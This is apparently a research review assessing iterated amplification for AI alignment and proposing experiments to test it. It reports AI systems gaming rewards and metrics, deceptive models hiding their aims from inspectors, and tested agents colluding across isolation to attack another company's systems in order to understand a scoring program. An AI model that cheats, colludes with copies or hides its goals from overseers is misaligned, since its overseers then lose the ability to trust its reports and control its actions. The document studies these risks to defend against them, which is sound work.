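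The documents made cheating more likely, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it does. For IDA, the result means that a flaw in the amplified system's scoring could do more harm. Wei Dai had worried that such a flaw would lead a model to give bad answers to the questions it affects, but it might also change how the model behaves on everything else. The researchers largely prevented the spread with a simple remedy, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks.

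### Inspecting the model as it learns

Christiano wanted the overseer to look inside the model, because answers alone don't reveal a model's aims. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he said he would largely give up hope for his approach if somebody convinced him this was impossible. He had earlier considered training a very large number of different models and checking their predictions against one another, so that a dishonest one would stand out. Yudkowsky estimated that this would make the system a million times slower. Christiano agreed that such a slowdown was unacceptable, and by then he had already become more hopeful about inspection.

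In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, worked out where inspection would fit. As *X* improves, researchers regularly replace the version of it that the amplified system uses. At each replacement, Amplify(*H*, *X*) examines *X* with tools that show what is happening inside the network and by searching for inputs that make it misbehave. If the inspection finds a problem, the researchers can fix it or start again.

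Inspections have to be frequent enough to catch a model soon after it becomes deceptive, because it may then begin to hide the evidence. The schedule also ensures that the overseer is at least as capable as anything *X* has been trained to imitate. But *X* may become more capable than the systems it imitates by finding a shorter way to do the same work, and Hubinger notes that it has to do this for the method to be competitive. Even a more capable overseer could miss a hidden aim if aims are easier to hide than to find.

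Hubinger's proposal therefore needs *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside neural networks, to provide tools that work even on a model that may be trying to defeat them. It also needs ordinary training to produce networks that are clear enough to pass the checks. If no model passed, the method would be safe but would produce no usable model.

He suggests looking for myopia, a simpler property than honesty. A *myopic* model chooses each answer only by how close it is to what the amplified system would give, ignoring the answer's consequences. Such a model has no reason to deceive anyone for the sake of a later opportunity. A model that does consider consequences might give the overseer simpler and less useful answers to make the overseer's next response easier to predict. Checking that a model is myopic may be easier than searching it for every possible bad aim, but researchers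 would still have to interpret the network well enough to tell.

In another version, researchers train *X* on the inspection results as well as on the answers, which pushes the model away from what the overseer judges dangerous. This could stop a harmful aim from forming, whereas inspection without this training could only discover it afterwards. But a model trained to pass an inspection may learn only to satisfy the inspector, which would make the inspection another imperfect proxy for what the overseer wants.

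Current tools can sometimes find a hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and trained it not to admit this. Four teams then tried to find the aim. The three that could study the network and its training data all succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. The result supports Hubinger's emphasis on looking inside the model. But the researchers had planted the aim using documents that the successful teams could search, and an aim that arose by accident might leave no such evidence in the training data. Models' written reasoning is also getting harder to monitor. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in this way than the model before it.

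An amplified overseer would probably divide the inspection as it divides everything else, with each copy examining a small part of the network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, warns that no single part would reveal deception, because deception comes from how the parts interact. This is Yudkowsky's objection applied inside a single model. Each part would have to be harmless by itself and also unable to coordinate with the others. One artificial neuron behaves simply, for instance, but its behaviour is correlated with that of many others.

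### Do copies need managing?

Christiano and colleagues expected copies to need less managing than employees, since copies have no careers or rivalries. But copies without rivalries can still have aims that differ from the overseer's. If a model has acquired an aim of its own, its copies will probably share it, and they may cooperate on it more smoothly than people would. A fraud that needs 50 employees is likely to include someone who reports it, because employees differ from one another, but a team of copies may lack that protection.

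In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and that stealing the answers mattered less.

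OpenAI had not trained these agents by IDA. No overseer was splitting up their work and passing on intentions from one round to the next, so the incident does not show that the method fails. The agents could also act on computer networks for a long time, whereas a copy in the 2018 experiment could only answer a question. An IDA system that limited its copies in this way would give them far fewer opportunities to do something similar.

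The incident is still evidence against two assumptions IDA's defenders have relied on. One is that the design is enough to keep copies separate. Copies have many ways to communicate in meta-execution, and in versions of HCH where they exchange long documents and remember earlier questions. Developers would have to enforce the limits on those channels and monitor what passes through them, as they would in any system under attack.

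The other assumption is that a bad copy will be outnumbered. Votes among copies protect the group only while most of them refuse to take part, and here about 58 per cent joined in. If joining were a vote in favour, a majority of three randomly chosen agents would have approved the attack about 62 per cent of the time, so voting would have been slightly worse than trusting one agent. About 500 agents did not join, but an overseer also needs at least one of them to report the others to someone outside the group who can stop them.

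## Which experiments can be run now, and what would each settle?

Researchers could test several of the doubts about IDA on small open models for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars per test. In July 2019, Evans and colleagues proposed three such projects, which they weren't working on themselves but hoped others would. Researchers have since done parts of all three under other names.

### The projects proposed in 2019

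One project was to train a model by IDA on school mathematics. A program written by Saxton and colleagues generates unlimited questions and answers in algebra, calculus, probability and number theory. A question might define g(y) = y − 2 and f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³, and ask for the derivative of f at x = 1. One copy of the model could write f as 3x³ + x² − 2x, another could differentiate that to get 9x² + 2x − 2, and another could substitute x = 1 and get 9. The baseline was a Transformer with 30 million parameters, trained on correct answers. It got 76 per cent of questions right when the quantities were in the range it had trained on, and 50 per cent when they were outside it.

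People could write the decompositions, or researchers could get them by running the question-writing program in reverse. Evans and colleagues suggested starting with the program. They thought people's usual ways of solving problems were unlikely to be the most useful for training, so researchers would have to find out which decompositions help and teach people to write them. They also proposed a good control, in which a model trains on the same decompositions but writes out the decomposition and the answer together, without calling any copies.

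Later work covers part of this plan. Zhang and Parkes's model taught itself longer additions, and LADDER's models practised integrals that a program could check. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves conditions under which moving from easy problems to hard ones works better than training on a fixed mixture. But its loop keeps only answers that pass a reward check, so a better model has more accepted answers to learn from in the next round. A task without a usable reward wouldn't offer this help. None of these loops had one model learn from people how to split problems in many different ways, with nothing to check its answers.

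Another project was to train a network on the internal steps of computer programs. A program divides its work into procedures, which call smaller procedures, down to basic operations such as adding two digits. In *neural program interpretation*, a network learns from a record of all these calls as well as from the program's inputs and outputs. By 2019, one such network could call its own procedures recursively and solved every test problem, though the tasks were simple. Evans and colleagues wanted to add distillation, so that a single call to the network could replace a long series of steps. They expected this to be difficult, because the network would usually make larger errors on inputs unlike its training examples.

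Zhang and Parkes did something close to this for one procedure, column addition. The remaining work is to train one network on many programs, then use the same set-up to teach it from people's decompositions in ordinary language. Programs are a good place to start because each one already supplies an exact decomposition, so if the trained network fails, the researchers know that the decomposition wasn't at fault.

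The remaining project was to have the system choose when to amplify. It would always make one fast call, then decide whether the question was worth several more. *Machine Learning Projects on IDA*, a short summary of the proposals, describes the aim as spending more computation on inputs that are "hard but solvable". This could also save money in training, because questions that the distilled model already answers perfectly don't need to be amplified.

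Developers have applied this idea in several ways, such as Anthropic's rules for how many sub-agents to use for a question. Zhang and colleagues went further and trained a model with 8 billion parameters partly to recognise when another call would be useful. They recorded a much larger model's attempts, filtered them, and trained the small model to imitate the ones they kept. This took 48 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips and improved the small model substantially.

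Knowing which answers to doubt is still difficult. Evans and colleagues suggested using a calibrated model, meaning one whose confidence matches how often it is right. But a model that gets 70 per cent of questions right and always reports 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't show which questions to split. Shi and colleagues measured how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, Claude Sonnet was more confident in the right one about 73 per cent of the time and Gemini about 68 per cent, where chance would be 50. A system that used this confidence to decide which questions to amplify would miss many of its mistakes.

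### Sandwiching and the share of the gap recovered

To test oversight, researchers need a task on which the overseer knows less than the model but someone else can judge the result. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a design in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts use the method under test to try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who then judge how well the non-experts did.

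*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which non-experts keep working with a model until they are convinced that it does the task well. If the experts disagree, the researchers change the method and start again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to correct the overseers of a model that surpasses every expert.

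Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest method, letting people chat with the model. Participants answered exam questions from the MMLU collection and questions about long stories from QuALITY, with only five minutes for each story. Existing answer keys took the place of experts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
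| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

One way to summarise such results comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which a weak model plays the part of the human supervisor. Researchers measure three scores, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also sets out step by step. The weak score is the supervisor's own. The trained score is what a stronger model achieves after learning from the supervisor's labels. The ceiling score is what the stronger model achieves after training on correct answers. The share of the gap recovered is

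(trained score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

As a made-up example, if the supervisor scores 50, the stronger model it trains scores 65, and the same model trained on correct answers scores 80, then the stronger model has closed (65 − 50) / (80 − 50), or one half, of the gap. A result of 0 means the stronger model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

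The same formula applies to the sandwiching results, with the experts' scores as the ceiling. People who chatted with the model closed 0.55 of the gap between people alone and experts on MMLU, and 0.63 on QuALITY. But IDA needs people and the model together to do better than the model alone. When the gap is measured from the model's best score instead, they closed 0.40 of it on MMLU and 0.37 on QuALITY.

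The participants also worked out a form of decomposition on their own. They found it helpful to ask the model for definitions and single facts before asking about the whole question, and to clear the conversation and ask separately whether each option was true. This is much like consulting separate copies of the model. But they saw the correct answer after every question, which showed them which tactics worked, and an overseer in IDA wouldn't have that help. The researchers removed one unusually good participant from each group of five, so only four people's answers counted for each collection. On MMLU, the group was wrong about 19 per cent of the time even when its combined confidence was as high as the scale allowed.

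The share of the gap recovered can also be misleading. If the weak supervisor scores 78 and the ceiling is 80, a one-point gain recovers half the gap. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that in image recognition the share was large when the supervisor was nearly as good as the ceiling and small when it was far behind. Researchers should therefore publish the supervisor's score, the trained model's score and the ceiling.

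Anyone who optimises the measure directly will run into Goodhart's law. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for better training methods. The agents raised the share of the gap recovered from 0.23, the best the researchers had managed by hand, to 0.97, for about $18,000. They also found ways to score well without using the weak supervisor. On mathematics problems, for example, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct. One of their better methods had recovered 0.78 of the gap on small models, but on Claude Sonnet 4 it added only half a point of accuracy, which could have been chance.

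### One full test of the loop

A full test should use questions in ordinary language that have known answers, can be split in many ways, and are new to every model. Researchers could base these questions on invented records. For example, a program could generate a database of stations, contracts and fault reports for a fictional transit authority with hundreds of stations, and a language model could turn the database into ordinary documents. The researchers would know every answer from the database. Questions could range from easy ones, such as whether one station has a lift, to hard ones, such as which of two designs would leave fewer disabled passengers without a route during repairs. Answering the latter would require dozens of facts and some thought about which facts matter.

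With five levels of difficulty, the test could run like this:

1. Researchers train a small open model, such as Qwen3-8B, on correct answers to the easiest questions only.
2. People split harder questions, using the model to answer the subquestions, and write 1,000 decompositions in total. They write about 250 before each round, because the best way to split a question may change as the model improves.
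3. The model learns to imitate these decompositions, and copies of it answer the questions at the second level. A new model trains to give the same answers directly.
4. The cycle repeats for the third, fourth and fifth levels. No correct answer is available to filter the training data, choose the settings or decide when to stop.
5. After all training ends, the researchers score every version of the model on 2,000 new questions from the hardest level.

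The score after step 1 is the weak score. The researchers find the ceiling by training the same model on correct answers at every level. In each of three more controls, a model trains on its own answers for the same number of rounds.

| Control | How it answers the practice questions | What it would mean if IDA did better |
|---|---|---|
| No decomposition | One short call for each question | Splitting adds something to ordinary self-training |
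| Equal computation | One model reasons for as many tokens as all the copies used | The gain doesn't come just from thinking for longer |
| Decompositions written by the model | The model splits questions from a prompt, with no human examples | People's choice of subquestions improves the answers |

The case for priority would be considerably stronger if IDA recovered at least half the gap, beat all three controls, and was still improving in the last round. The other experiments without an external reward have mostly used arithmetic and mazes. With 2,000 questions, a difference of more than about three points between two models would be hard to explain by chance. The researchers should still train each version three times, because results vary between training runs.

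Suppose IDA goes from 50 to 65 but the equal-computation control reaches 64. The loop would have worked, but splitting would have added almost nothing, and developers would have little reason to use it. If IDA only matched the version that uses decompositions written by the model, the method would look capable, but the test would provide no evidence that human guidance helps. That guidance might still matter for questions of value, which this test leaves out.

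If IDA failed, researchers could compare the amplified answers with the distilled model's answers in each round to find where it went wrong. One failure with a small model would be little evidence against IDA, but repeated failures with larger models and different tasks would greatly weaken the case for it, especially if the same models learned well from correct answers.

The cost is moderate, perhaps $25,000 to $40,000 plus several months of researchers' time. Training four versions for four rounds each, plus the ceiling model, takes 17 runs, or 51 if each is done three times. If every run takes 48 H100 hours, as Zhang and colleagues' did, and an hour costs about $3, training costs roughly $7,000. Generating the answers might cost as much again. A thousand decompositions at half an hour each would cost $10,000 at $20 an hour, the minimum Bowman and colleagues' participants were paid, and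 skilled writers would charge more.

Even a complete success would leave doubt about questions that nobody can check. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested models trained with weak supervision to judge answers. The best method matched training on correct labels when the test questions came from the same source as the training questions. On questions from a different source, it fell 5.45 points short of a model trained on correct labels from that source. Only 0.23 points of that gap came from the weak supervision, so perfect labels from the original source would hardly have helped. A model that learned perfectly from invented transit records could likewise do worse at choosing a real transit system, and nobody could measure how much worse.

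### Does a planted flaw grow or fade?

A cheaper experiment could test the claim that each model passes its helpfulness on to the next. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) provide most of the design in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for people, and repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' outputs. Another model scored how strongly each trait showed, up to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the starting model's.

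Traits mostly held steady or faded when each new model started from the original and imitated its predecessor. In the version that used documents, they grew in only 12 of 270 trials. But traits grew reliably when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent outputs to the original model's. Restarting from the original each round mostly prevented this growth. IDA could resemble either setup, because the 2018 algorithm trained one model continuously, as in the second, but had it imitate answers, as in the first.

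Roe and colleagues' loop had no overseer and no amplification, so the new test would add both. Researchers could start with a model that flatters users and compare three ways of training its successors: plain copying, imitation of an amplified system, and rewards from an amplified system. They would run each for ten rounds, both with a fresh start every round and with continuous training. If overseers and copies correct the flaw, flattery should fade faster with the two amplified methods than with plain copying.

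The researchers should also plant a good trait, such as admitting doubt. Roe and colleagues think traits fade partly because imitation always loses something, and imitation could lose helpfulness just as easily as flattery. The results would strengthen IDA's safety argument if the flaw faded while the good trait survived, and weaken it if both faded at the same rate or if the flaw grew when an amplified system gave the rewards.

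Each version needs several runs because results can differ even from the same starting model. When Roe and colleagues repeated a case in which flattery had grown ten times from the same starting model, it grew in only five, and a case of superstitious optimism did not grow again when repeated. With five runs of each version for each trait, the test needs about 600 short training runs. Wen and colleagues' runs on a 4-billion-parameter model took less than two hours each, so at $3 an hour the training would cost under $4,000. Generating the answers and paying a few overseers might bring the total to $10,000.

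The main limit is that the researchers know which flaw to measure. A model that hid its aims from the overseer would probably hide them from the scoring model too.

### Do the pieces still ask the original question?

GPT-5-mini split a transcript about a manipulative AI tutor into questions about gardening, so even perfect answers could not have revealed the manipulation. Researchers can test for this fault separately from the quality of the answers. They would collect about 200 questions whose purpose is easy to lose when they are split, such as whether an adviser is manipulating someone or whether a cheap transit design hides a safety problem. A person, a model trained on people's splits, and a model given only a prompt would each split every question.

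Experts would then answer every subquestion correctly, and people who hadn't seen the source material would combine the answers. If the final answer was still wrong, either the subquestions had left out something necessary or the person had combined the answers badly. The researchers could find out which by asking an expert whether the subanswers were enough to settle the question. They should also test splits two and three levels deep, because the purpose of the original question could be lost at levels below the one a person sees.

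The case for priority would gain most if the trained model preserved the original question about as well as people did, even at the third level. If people's splits often failed to preserve the question, better imitation wouldn't help, and IDA's central assumption would be in doubt. If only the prompted model failed, that would suggest human examples are worth paying for. Three kinds of split at three levels make 1,800 cases. At ten minutes each, the combining would take 300 hours and cost $6,000, and paying the experts could easily double that.

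Sometimes the person asking a question doesn't yet know exactly what they want, so there is no settled answer that splitting the question could lose. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies this problem with users who lack the expertise to specify or check a piece of software, and aims to bring the results close to what expert supervision would achieve. A similar comparison with expert supervision would suit the transit example, where part of the overseer's job is to find out what the city values. But experts can only notice that a split has left out a consideration if they already know it matters, and on a question beyond human scale, everyone might overlook the same one.

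### Do overseers catch errors they missed before?

In Shi and colleagues' study, people were less likely to correct the model's mistakes under delegation, but the groups may have differed from the start, and the model chose the subtasks. A new experiment could address both problems by assigning people to groups at random and letting some of them choose the subtasks.

The new experiment's items could follow the pattern in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 participants each supervised an AI agent on six tasks, two with "silent" defects, two with "blatant" defects and two with none. Including tasks without defects keeps an overseer from doing well by objecting to everything. Participants who rated themselves more proficient in Python supervised more effectively, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so the new experiment should record how much each overseer knows about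 the subject.

Each person would first judge an item alone and write down a verdict. They would then look again with one of four kinds of support:

- no help at all, because people may notice errors just by looking twice;
- an ordinary chat with the model;
- answers to subquestions that the model chose;
- answers to subquestions that the person wrote before seeing any reply.

Ordinary chat can be a hard baseline to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with human participants in which more elaborate oversight methods did no better overall than letting people consult the model freely. One reason may be that experts judged many of the model's research guidelines in the second study unhelpful.

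Researchers should report the number of errors people newly catch, minus the number they had caught alone but then let through. Suppose people catch 36 of 100 errors alone. If they find 20 more with help but let through 25 they had already caught, they end up with 31, and the help has made oversight worse. The case for IDA would be stronger if people who wrote their own subquestions gained clearly more than those who chatted or simply looked twice. If they lost corrections, as Shi and colleagues' raters did, more capable copies might make the overseer less useful, and researchers would have good reason to prioritise methods that protect independent judgement.

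With 300 items, four kinds of support and three people for each combination, the experiment needs 3,600 ten-minute judgements, which would cost about $12,000. Researchers would have planted or already known about most of the errors, so the test couldn't show whether overseers would find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.
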